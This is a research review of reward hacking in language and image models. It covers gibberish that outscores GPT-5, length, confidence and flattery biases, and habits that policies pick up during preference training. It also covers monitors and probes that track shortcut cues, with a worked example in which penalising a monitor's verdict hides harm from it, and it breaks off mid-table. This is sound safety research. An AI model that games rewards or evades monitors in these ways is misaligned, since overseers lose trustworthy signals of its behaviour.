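Ordinary training against a reward model mostly leads to features that people can read, such as stock openings, repeated themes and extra length. A search that goes outside natural language can find gibberish that strong reward models score far above good answers, but anyone can recognise it as such. None of the studies described here found a policy exploiting a text feature that people cannot detect at all.

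Text leaves less room for such features than images do. A pixel can change by an amount too small to see, but a changed word is visible to anyone who compares the two versions. The exceptions are characters that look alike on screen and, perhaps, statistical patterns in wording that cannot be seen in any single word. Most exploits of text should therefore be either visible strings that make no sense to people or readable features that people overlook.

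### Every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion weights. Those built on Gemma 2 have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens and those built on Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. The search therefore covered every possible one-token answer.

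The two models that the paper discusses most closely gave their highest scores to familiar words, "LOVE" in one and "freedom" in the other. The oddest high scorer was "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the feeling that every stranger has a life as rich as one's own, but even that is a sensible answer. Both models gave very low scores to slurs, words for violence and fragments of code, but also to ordinary names for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these names occur mostly in rejected answers in the training data. The low scores for these names are an over-sensitivity error of the legible but unnoticed kind, since anyone can read the words but few would guess how they affect the score.

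Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for questions about the "best" thing and in seven for questions about the "worst". The result for "best" could be explained by positive words being more common in English. After an adjustment for sentiment, the effect appeared in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". If the effect is real, rare tokens score lower on average, although a few could still have accidentally high scores.

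The researchers then built longer answers with a gradient-guided search that swapped tokens. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. Meaningless features therefore start to raise the reward once an answer is longer than one token and a search optimises it.

Reward models may not share these weaknesses, so a word that one model overrates may not raise another's score. In a separate test, the ten models ranked thousands of things and ideas from Wikipedia. The rank correlation averaged only 0.55 between pairs of models, and 0.29 between models and people.

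### Length, confidence and agreement

Length and flattery are the best-known biases of language reward models, and they persist in strong recent ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking. To separate length from correctness, it used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a correct one padded to about 477.

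An older DeBERTa-based reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Even among wrong answers, they scored the confident version higher than the hesitant one.

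To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers a reward model ranked correctly when the user offered no opinion. They then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five models they tested now favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A policy trained against such a model could raise its score by agreeing with mistaken users, and those users might not notice.

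The proposed correction works on the reward model's internal activity. For length, the researchers record the activity h at the last token, just before the scoring layer, for padded and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The correction removes whatever part of the activity lies along it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

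Suppose the scoring layer adds 0.5 points for each unit of activity along p. Removing this contribution lowers the score of a padded answer with p · h = 4 by 2 points and that of a concise answer with p · h = 1 by 0.5 points, which eliminates the 1.5-point advantage from padding.

In the DeBERTa model, this reduced the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark not used to find the direction. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

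The method also reduced the penalty for doubt, but it failed on flattery. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to side with users, whether the users were right or wrong. Agreement is often a sign of a correct response, so a reward model may encode the two together.

Formatting is another legible cue. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that were identical except for one element of style. The reward model FsfairX scored the version with bold text higher 95.5% of the time, and the version with lists higher 68.5% of the time. Some of this preference comes from people. In a collection of votes from chatbot users, the preferred answers were longer (192 words against 160) and contained lists more often (39% against 32%).

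A very small amount of data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every answer with bold text from a training set, then added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the total) in which the bold version won. The preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. This fits the theory that networks readily learn features they can compute by adding up evidence from single tokens.

### Rewording an answer until it loses

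If a reward model measured only quality, rewording two answers without changing their meaning would not change which one wins. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to a standard test set and found that they often changed which answer ten leading reward models scored higher. The clearest case was mathematics, where every correct solution in the original data had its result in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one comparison, so some of the apparent skill at checking mathematics had come from recognising the format.

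For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, ordinary paraphrases lowered accuracy on chat questions by 5 percentage points, while the other edits lowered it by 16 on average.

A targeted search for the right paraphrase is more effective. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) borrows the idea of non-robust features from Ilyas and colleagues' work on images. It used gradients to find the words in each answer that most affected its score, and GPT-4o to reword the text at those places, repeating this until the worse answer beat the better one. A second test appended sentences, such as a warning after the better answer and a claim to be helpful and safe after the worse one. A third test used a reward model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed its preferences.

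These manipulations differ in what a reader would notice. "SUDO" is visible but meaningless, and it sits in the prompt, where a policy could not put it. The appended sentences and the paraphrases are both legible, but the paraphrases are harder to spot as manipulation because each version reads normally and nothing marks the words that matter. Some paraphrases also changed more than the wording. In one published example, the rewrite of a calm reply to someone who drinks to relax begins with "Wow", which could reasonably lower a person's opinion of the reply.

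The researchers tried to detect the reversed preferences from the reward model's internal activity. On a dataset about harmless behaviour, a small classifier given this activity directly scored 51% to 56% on paraphrases, little better than chance. They then passed the activity through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, which makes separate features easier to tell apart. Given that list, the classifier scored 92% to 95%. But GPT-4o had rewritten the altered answers and not the originals, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording.

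Repair was harder than detection. A correction learned from the sparse features restored the right ranking in 81% to 100% of cases with appended sentences, depending on the model and dataset, but in only 21% to 82% of cases with paraphrases. The paraphrase result was lowest for the strong reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. An appended sentence seems to activate a few distinctive features, while a paraphrase spreads its effect over many words.

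Training can create a dependence on phrasing even when no one makes a mistake. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model scored "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", two correct answers to the same question, 0.25 points apart. One training method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group as a winner and a loser, and the Bradley-Terry loss then pushes their scores further apart. For this pair, only the phrasing can explain the difference.

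### One small error

Reward models do not generally overlook an error in a single symbol, although the low-sensitivity bias of transformers suggests that they might. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared mistakes that language models made naturally with subtle mistakes that a model inserted when told to. The natural ones were harder for reward models to catch, and the paper calls reward models "adept at picking up on induced errors".

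In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model built on Qwen3-32B scored answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest, and adding "GA", which turns it into a town in Georgia, lowered the score. Part of the drop may be due to the extra text, because a longer answer that was entirely correct also scored below "Rome" alone.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by placing errors in long answers. It inserted false facts or harmful phrases at different positions in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. It paired each altered answer with a copy that had a true or harmless statement in the same place and was otherwise identical. It tested a standard reward model and GPT-4o, which gives its verdict in words. GPT-4o missed more errors as answers grew longer, especially errors in the middle. The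 standard reward model was equally accurate at all lengths but caught errors best near the end.

That stability is consistent with a score that averages over tokens. A single error would affect an average less in a longer text, but Huang and colleagues inserted one error per 1,000 tokens, so an answer of 8,000 tokens contained eight. The effect of position does conflict with a plain average, which would weight every token equally.

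A network that has read much of the internet can also spot a false fact easily, because a few neighbouring words are enough to reveal it. The theory predicts more trouble when correctness depends on many symbols jointly, as in a long calculation. Huang and colleagues left mathematical reasoning out of the insertion test, but their main benchmark includes complete solutions, some correct and some not. Most standard reward models picked the correct one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models that can reason in words before judging, the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 90%, but GPT-4o reached only 73%. This fits the prediction that writing out steps makes the check easier. However, the models differ in many other ways, and a wrong solution of several thousand tokens may contain more than one mistake.

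RM-Bench, another test set, comes closer to the case of two answers that differ by one sign. *RightDiff* (2026) describes it as combining injected errors in mathematics, code and other subjects with differences in polish. A wrong ranking can therefore mean either that the reward model missed the error or that it gave more weight to polish. The cleanest test would change only one sign in a long calculation, but none of these studies reports such a test.

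### Gibberish that beats GPT-5

Reward models can give very high scores to text that means nothing. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They converted everything the policy wrote into non-language before the reward model scored it. They used two versions of this conversion and repeated the experiment with a second reward model, built on Qwen. Each result covers 800 responses to 100 prompts, and GPT-5 wrote the reference answers.

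| Text scored | Llama-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised gibberish, version A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, version B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The optimised text consists of repeated fragments of code, punctuation and words from unrelated languages. At the average scores for version B on the Llama-based model, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that about one person in 260 billion prefers GPT-5's answer.

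The row for random tokens and the scores at the start of training both show that the reward models do not simply overrate unfamiliar text. Before any optimisation, version B averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and about 1% of its responses scored higher than their references. The high scores came from particular patterns, which reinforcement learning found using only the reward model's scores, not its gradients or weights.

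The patterns do not add a little to the score each time they appear, as bold text does when a reward model favours it. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut version A responses short and scored what was left. The average score on the Llama-based model was about +7 with 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, and above +30 with all 2,048. Small contributions from single tokens could not easily produce such a jump. Perhaps the end of the text matters most, because reward models of this kind usually compute their score from the activity at the last token.

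The experiment shows that a leading reward model has severe errors and that optimisation can reach them, but not that ordinary training would reach them. The set-up prevented the policy from submitting readable text, so it could not improve its answers instead. The researchers also switched off the KL penalty.

With that penalty, the gibberish would have had little chance. At τ = 0.1, a lead of 26.3 points makes up for a starting probability that is e^263, or about 10^114, times lower. Spread over 2,048 tokens, that allows each token to be only about 1.14 times less likely, on average, than a token in an ordinary answer. A jumble of code and unrelated languages is far less likely than that under a normal chat model, at least until the repetition makes it predictable.

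Even if a policy did arrive there, people would notice such a visible but meaningless exploit. The danger is greater when no person reads the outputs, for example when a reward model is used to filter millions of training examples.

### What ordinary training produces

Preference training that starts from normal language leads to much milder exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 35 billion weights to reply to patients as a counsellor and to write short stories. The rewards came from models trained on the preferences of psychologists and readers. A term in the training loss penalised changing the policy too fast.

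The reward scores kept rising for 200 steps, but quality on outside benchmarks rose and then fell, as in the curves Gao and colleagues measured. The counselling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

The policy's new habits were easy to read. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Many replies also became longer and ended with a question offering two options. Almost every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Nothing is wrong with one reply that begins with "Okay", so people could read each reply and still miss the exploit unless they compared many outputs.

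The habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. The policy reasons in words before writing a story, and the share of this reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

Baldo and colleagues found these patterns by having a language model read samples of the output and describe suspicious behaviour. This method can only find patterns that a language model can describe, so it would probably miss an unreadable one. However, when the researchers penalised the patterns as they appeared, the benchmark scores stayed well above those of ordinary training, although the reward scores ended lower. This suggests that readable patterns account for much of the damage, though not necessarily all of it.

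The researchers also retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against the retrained reward model still raised its score while the quality of its responses fell, mostly through different habits. Reward models apparently contain many more exploitable cues than any one training run reveals.

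A chat model can also pick up a reward model's bias towards formatting. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a chat model against their deliberately biased reward models, it used more bold text and lists, although it had already used both often. They point out that changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content.

These exploits are easy to read because of where the policy starts. It already opens some responses with words like "Okay", so a small gain in score is enough for training to make such an opening common. Training can't reinforce gibberish that the policy never writes, even when that gibberish scores 26 points more.

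### Candidates for features that nobody can read

Look-alike characters are the clearest case of a text feature that readers cannot detect. The Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е" look the same to a reader but have different codes, so a reward model receives different tokens. Wu and colleagues included such substitutions among their edits, but they changed both answers in a pair. They therefore tested whether the ranking stayed the same, not whether a substitution could raise a score.

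A KL penalty would not necessarily prevent this exploit. A policy might normally put a Cyrillic letter into an English word in one answer out of a million. If doing so added 1.4 points to the score, the policy optimised at τ = 0.1 would do it in about half of its answers. No study described here reports a policy learning to do this. Simple software could also find every such character, even though people reading the text could not.

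Spaces at the start of an answer are equally hard to see. In the published lists for two of the models that Christian and colleagues tested, some words appear both with and without a leading space, and the scores for the two forms never differ by more than 0.07. This is mildly reassuring, but the lists include only extreme scores, so a word whose two forms scored very differently would not have appeared twice.

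A subtler candidate is resemblance to a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to an answer, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the answer fits that model's style unusually well. All five reward models' scores correlated with these values. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers.

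A reader sees every word of such an answer but probably cannot tell that Llama assigns it a slightly higher probability than Qwen does, though the researchers did not test this with readers. Of the text features in the evidence, this one comes closest to being both common and imperceptible. But the correlation may not be a flaw in the reward model. If one language model writes better answers than the others, answers that resemble its own will tend to deserve higher scores. The researchers also did not train a policy to see whether it would drift towards the favoured style.

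The evidence for strictly imperceptible exploits in text is therefore weak, but much of the search for exploits has relied on reading outputs, which can't reveal imperceptible ones. A more direct test would be to take answers from a trained policy, have another model reword them without changing their meaning, length or format, and score them again with the reward model. If readers rated the two versions equally but most of the gain in score from training disappeared, the policy had been exploiting details of wording that people do not notice.

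## What do safety classifiers and other monitors respond to?

Monitors respond to whatever separates the classes in their training data, which is often not the property their developers care about. Detectors of AI-generated images use traces that people can hardly see. Some of these traces are sound evidence, but others are accidental results of how the files were saved. Text safety classifiers and probes of internal activity mostly respond to cues that people can understand, such as refusal wording or obedience to an instruction. Researchers have analysed image detectors by spatial frequency, but none of the studies described here measures the function frequency or average sensitivity of a text classifier or a probe.

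### Peaks left by upsampling

Monitors can use evidence that people can't see. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs of faces with faces generated by StyleGAN, one of the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that were the leading image generators of the late 2010s. When a website showed people one face of each kind, their accuracy at telling them apart reportedly reached at most about 75%. The average frequency spectrum of 10,000 generated faces contained a regular grid of peaks that was absent from the photographs' spectrum. A linear classifier distinguished generated faces from photographs with 75.8% accuracy using pixels and 100% accuracy using frequency spectra.

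The linear classifier's gain must come from the logarithm of each wave's strength, which Frank and colleagues took after converting the pixels to waves. The conversion alone can't help, because it only produces weighted sums of pixels, which a linear classifier can already compute. A wave's crests fall in different places in different pictures, so they tend to cancel in a weighted sum of pixels, but the wave's strength doesn't depend on where they fall.

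The peaks come from upsampling. A GAN starts with a small grid of numbers and repeatedly doubles its width and height. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) analyses the two usual ways of doing this. One way inserts zeros between the existing values and applies a small learned filter. A row of equal values 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, so an even patch now contains the finest alternating pattern possible. More generally, when a row of 64 values grows to 128, a wave with k cycles across the row gains an equally strong copy with 64 − k cycles. Broad waves dominate photographs, so their copies put strong waves at the highest frequencies, where a photograph has very little. The other way fills the gaps with averages of neighbouring values, which suppresses the copies but also leaves the fine detail too weak.

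The learned filters could in principle correct the distortion, but they are usually only three pixels wide, too small to target particular frequencies. In Durall and colleagues' experiments, such filters failed to correct the spectrum even when the training loss penalised the distortion. A GAN also trains its generator against a second network that judges whether pictures are real, but the peaks remained despite this training.

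A detector can reasonably rely on these peaks even though nobody can see them. The process it is supposed to detect produces them, so they are sound evidence as long as generators leave them and cameras don't. An invisible cue is a problem when it is only accidentally connected with the label.

### Detectors that learned file compression

GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors, stores its photographs as JPEG files, which discard some fine detail, and its generated images as PNG files, which discard none. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, suspected that detectors were learning this difference. They gave uncompressed photographs of faces to a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney, and it classified 80.4% of them as real. That rose to 94.8% after light JPEG compression of the same photographs and 100% after heavy compression. Because all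 the pictures were genuine, compression couldn't have destroyed any traces of generation, so the detector must have partly learned to recognise JPEG compression.

Detectors also did worse on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the compression and size differences between real and generated images from the training data, two network designs gained more than 11 percentage points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators. The compression cue, like a non-robust feature, had predicted the label very well on the original data, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal that the detectors relied on it.

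This mistake still occurs. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the real images share one compression setting and all the generated ones share another, so a program could sort them by their file headers without reading any pixels. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that the mismatch in GenImage made one detector appear to improve when the images were compressed. *BIAS-ID* (2026) reports that the scores of the detectors AIDE and SPAI shift with the level of JPEG compression, while B-Free's scores stay stable at low and moderate levels. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced B-Free, includes a test on real and generated images that are all in a raw format, so JPEG traces can't help a detector tell them apart.

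### What newer image detectors use

Many newer detectors of generated images add a simple classifier to a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on general images. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained such a classifier on images from one generator and tested it on ten. On average across the generators, the classifier using the largest version of the foundation model DINOv3 scored a random generated image as more suspicious than a random photograph 98.8% of the time.

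To find out what the detector used, Cozzolino and colleagues turned real photographs partly into noise and had a diffusion model rebuild them. The more of the generation process a copy had been through, the more the detector's score moved towards "fake". The copies showed the same scenes as the originals, so the detector was not relying on impossible objects or extra fingers. The researchers also exchanged frequency bands between images and traced the cues mainly to low and middle spatial frequencies. This helps explain why the detector tolerates JPEG compression and resizing, which mostly remove fine detail.

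So a very slight change to a broad pattern can be just as hard for people to see as fine-grained evidence. A theory that predicts reliance only on pixel-level grain would not account for this kind of evidence. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025), another frequency analysis of detectors, also warns that findings about ordinary image classifiers do not transfer directly, because generated images have their own frequency patterns.

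Other detectors depend much more on lost fine detail. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) passed real photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. One detector then flagged 91% of them as fake. In a similar test by Cozzolino and colleagues, the DINOv3 detector's false alarms rose only from 2.1% to 4.5%. The trace left by rebuilding is faintly visible to people, since 153 participants judged edited pictures with 64% accuracy when it was present and 56% when it was absent. It is sound evidence that software has rebuilt the file, but not that anything in the scene is invented.

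Detectors of generated or edited images can do well on standard test sets and still do poorly on images that circulate online. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten visual detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy on this set, where guessing gives 50%. Each scored 5 to 36 percentage points below its own average on eight other test sets. One detector built on a foundation model dropped from 95% to 61%.

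General-purpose models that read both images and text did better, with an average of 73% and a best score of 79%. They relied partly on readable context, as their detection rate fell by an average of 13 points when they saw the picture without the surrounding post.

Small edits were especially hard to detect. In 17 of 20 pairs of an original photograph and an edited copy, most of the 24 systems tested accepted both as real, which is an over-smoothing error. One edited copy, submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone, differed from the original only by the removal of two parked vehicles. The benchmark measures how far accuracy falls but not which cue fails. Unfamiliar generators, small edits and damage from repeated sharing could all contribute to the drop.

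### Refusals, alarming words and style

Text safety classifiers have a problem similar to the JPEG problem. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train such classifiers. It contains 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". A classifier can therefore lower its loss by treating refusal language as proof of safety, even though a response may contain both a refusal and harmful content.

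This weakness varied widely across nine classifiers from six families. WildGuard was trained on that dataset, and at least one of three refusal phrases changed its verdict on 38% of harmful responses, while unrelated sentences did so on fewer than 1%. For two classifiers whose training data included more varied harmless responses, the refusal phrases changed the verdict on about 5%, close to the rate for unrelated sentences. These results fit the training data explanation, though the models also differ in other ways.

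WildGuard responded to the meaning of a refusal rather than to single keywords. More complete refusals changed more verdicts, while words from the same phrases that expressed no refusal changed no verdicts. Any reader would recognise that meaning, so this is a legible but unnoticed cue.

Paraphrasing a response can also change the label a safety classifier gives it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to paraphrase responses and recorded how often at least one paraphrase changed the label, for each of six classifiers.

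| Classifier's view of the original response | Responses whose label changed, ordinary paraphrases | Responses whose label changed, unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.1% to 0.8% | 6% to 49% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% | 69% to 91% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% | 20% to 85% |

When a classifier scored a response as clearly safe, ordinary paraphrases had little effect, but rewriting the response in an unfamiliar style, such as legal jargon or pirate talk, often caused a false alarm.

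The high figures in the other rows probably overstate the problem, because a response counts even if only one of its many paraphrases changes the label. If a response had ten independent paraphrases, a 7% chance of a change in each would produce a rate of 52%. Several of the results for confidently unsafe responses are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests small samples. Some labels may also have changed because the paraphrase changed the meaning. On a standard test of the model that checked for this, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning, before an optional stricter filter.

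Alarming words also cause false alarms. Pinneri and Louizos give an example of two polite refusals, one of which scored 0.98 for safety, while the other, which contains the word "unsafe", scored 0.41. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests safety checks for AI agents that act in physical settings, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 18.4% of harmless cases when it checked detailed plans, compared with 2.7% at the earlier perception stage. The paper suggests that action verbs in a plan look riskier out of context. Training can reduce these errors, and one classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless prompts in a test set built around harmful-sounding language.

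*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) comes closest to a frequency measurement of a text classifier. It tracked how classifiers' scores changed as the input included more of a text. Many scores jumped abruptly at a single unsafe-looking fragment. Such a jump doesn't imply high average sensitivity, since a classifier that detects a single word would also produce one.

The theory that neural networks favour simple functions may explain why classifiers learn such cues, but this is an inference. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives a bias towards simple features as an intuitive reason why models learn to refuse based on keywords and format, but it studies chat models' own refusals rather than monitors. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found that simple word and length features separate honest from malicious behaviour in one public sample of AI agents' records. A monitor trained or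 tested on such data could use these features as a shortcut, but the finding doesn't prove that it does.

### Probes that track obedience instead of truth

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity, so its output changes smoothly with that activity. But a small change to the text can change the activity abruptly, and the probe's output with it. The probe's spectral bias is therefore little help in predicting which properties of a text it will detect.

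The main danger is that a probe may detect only a correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that probes find activity that accompanies a concept, whether or not the model uses it, and that accidental matches are likely because there are so many dimensions. With 4,096 numbers per example, a linear probe can in general perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples.

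*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing probes for lies and deception detect falsehood or something that usually accompanies it. It introduces three datasets in which the false answer has a feature that the probes may be treating as a sign of truth. In the first, the model is more likely to give the false answer. In the second, the false answer agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. In the third, the false answer follows the instructions and the correct one doesn't. For example, the model is told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one appears in square brackets.

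A score of 1 means a probe always ranks true answers above false ones, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always does the reverse. On the Llama 3.3 70B model, all but one of the existing probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on the third test. They had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The exception scored 0.96 on the third test but 0 on the second.

Von Klinski and colleagues also tested probes outside such puzzles. They had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and presented true and false answers under the same character description. Existing probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90. A new probe, trained partly on examples where the instructions demand a false answer, scored 0.98, which suggests that the false cues had caused many of the failures. Other cues probably remain, since on another model one older probe passed all three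 tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 with the fact-denying characters.

Deception probes have similar problems. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that probes that do well on data like their training data can be unreliable on other data. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI, found that deception probes often give false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recitation.

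People can't read a model's activity directly, but they can understand cues like obedience, sarcasm and role-play once a test reveals them. It is harder to judge by reading how likely the model was to give an answer, so this cue is the closest of the four to being imperceptible.

### Watching and training

The damage a false cue does depends on how developers use the monitor's verdict. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are harmful, and the monitor misses the 1% of harmful outputs that happen to contain a false cue. Suppose also that harmful outputs earn 1 extra point from some other reward, and that any penalty for being flagged is 1 point. If the monitor doesn't change and raises no false alarms, the exact solution for training with a KL penalty at τ = 0.1 gives these results.

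| Training | Outputs that are harmful | Harmful outputs that the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% |
| Extra reward for harm, monitor only watches | 99.96% | 99% |
| Extra reward for harm, monitor's verdict is a penalty | 96% | 0.4% |
| No extra reward for harm, monitor's verdict is a penalty | 0.1% | 0.4% |

When the monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward, training produces a lot of harm, but the developers find out because the policy gains nothing from the misleading cue. When the verdict is used as a penalty, training produces almost as much harm, and the monitor reports almost none of it. Developers may still be tempted to use the penalty because, as the last row shows, it nearly eliminates harm when harm brings no other reward. Even then, the monitor can no longer detect the harm that remains.

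The calculation assumes that the policy already sometimes produces the misleading cue and that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, models trained against monitors can learn to evade some of them but not others.

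## Which safeguards follow, and how well do they work?

No safeguard tested so far removes all the errors an optimiser could exploit. If an image is blurred before it is scored, a policy gains almost no reward by adding noise that people can't see, but the blurring also hides detail that people care about. Adversarial training repairs weaknesses that a search can find. Averaging several reward models reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share.

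### Blurring the reward model's input

A low-pass filter removes fine detail from an image and keeps the broad patterns. The usual kind, Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The checkerboard score from earlier rises by 197 when every pixel changes by one 8-bit step. Blurring the image first, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels over 9-by-9 squares, reduces that rise to about 0.5. Unlike Kim and Sim's reward flattening, a filter therefore works even when the score rises steadily with the amount of grain.

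*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) compared this blur with JPEG compression and with dithering, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels (three here) and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. The tests used DINOv2, a vision foundation model, and attacks that changed each colour value by at most 3/255. One attack followed the gradient for 50 steps. A stronger one, SIA, was also designed to make changes that survive resizing, rotation and similar processing.

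| Images | No defence | JPEG | Blur | Dithering, then blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Gradient attack | 0% | 52.7% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| SIA | 0.4% | 2.8% | 69.7% | 79.6% |

These figures probably overstate how well blur would protect a reward model. Belousov and colleagues tested an attacker who anticipated the dithering, but they describe none who anticipated the blur. A policy trained on blurred pictures always adapts to the blur, because the blur affects its rewards. The policy could turn to coarser patterns, which the blur lets through. *DefenseSplat* (2026), a study of software that builds 3D scenes from photographs, found that attacks shifted from fine towards coarse detail as they grew stronger.

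Blur also made PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, less accurate on ordinary images. Its accuracy on questions with numerical answers fell from 72.7% to 56.9%. On an image 224 pixels wide, this blur leaves about 67% of the strength of a wave with 14 cycles across the image, 10% with 28 cycles and 3% with 56. People relied on the range from 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects in noise, so the blur removes much of what people use along with what they can't see.

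If the reward model scored blurred pictures, the generator would get no reward for adding fine noise, but also no penalty for spoiling hair or small lettering. Filtering therefore replaces an over-sensitivity error with an over-smoothing error. It also does not fix existing over-smoothing errors. An extra limb remains visible after blurring, and a reward model that ignored it before will still ignore it. That error needs a separate remedy, such as a reward that penalises artefacts.

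Two variations could reduce this drawback. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) found that filters and similar defences work particularly well when the network trains on images processed in the same way, so a developer could blur the pictures in the preference data too. A developer could also change the generator, for example by searching only the coarse part of its starting noise. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method called CPS, which is based on the idea that excessive randomness during image generation causes some reward hacking. This randomness leaves noise that a reward model may mistake for texture. Reducing the randomness would remove one source of exploitable grain without blurring the image.

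### Training on the failures that a search finds

Adversarial training looks for outputs that a reward model scores wrongly and adds them to its training data. For language models, the difficulty is to find such outputs without paying people to read thousands of answers. Adv-RM, a method that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, uses a second reward model as a stand-in for human doubt. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

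r₁ − λr₂, provided that r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers

where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ is the score from the second one. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.5 on the first model and −2 on the second earns the policy 21.5 points. An answer that both models overrate, at 3 each, earns −27. The search therefore avoids errors that the two models share, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

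They attacked three leading reward models and had four people compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the attack's answer and the people preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Swapping in synonyms | Ordinary training for too long |
|---|---|---|---|
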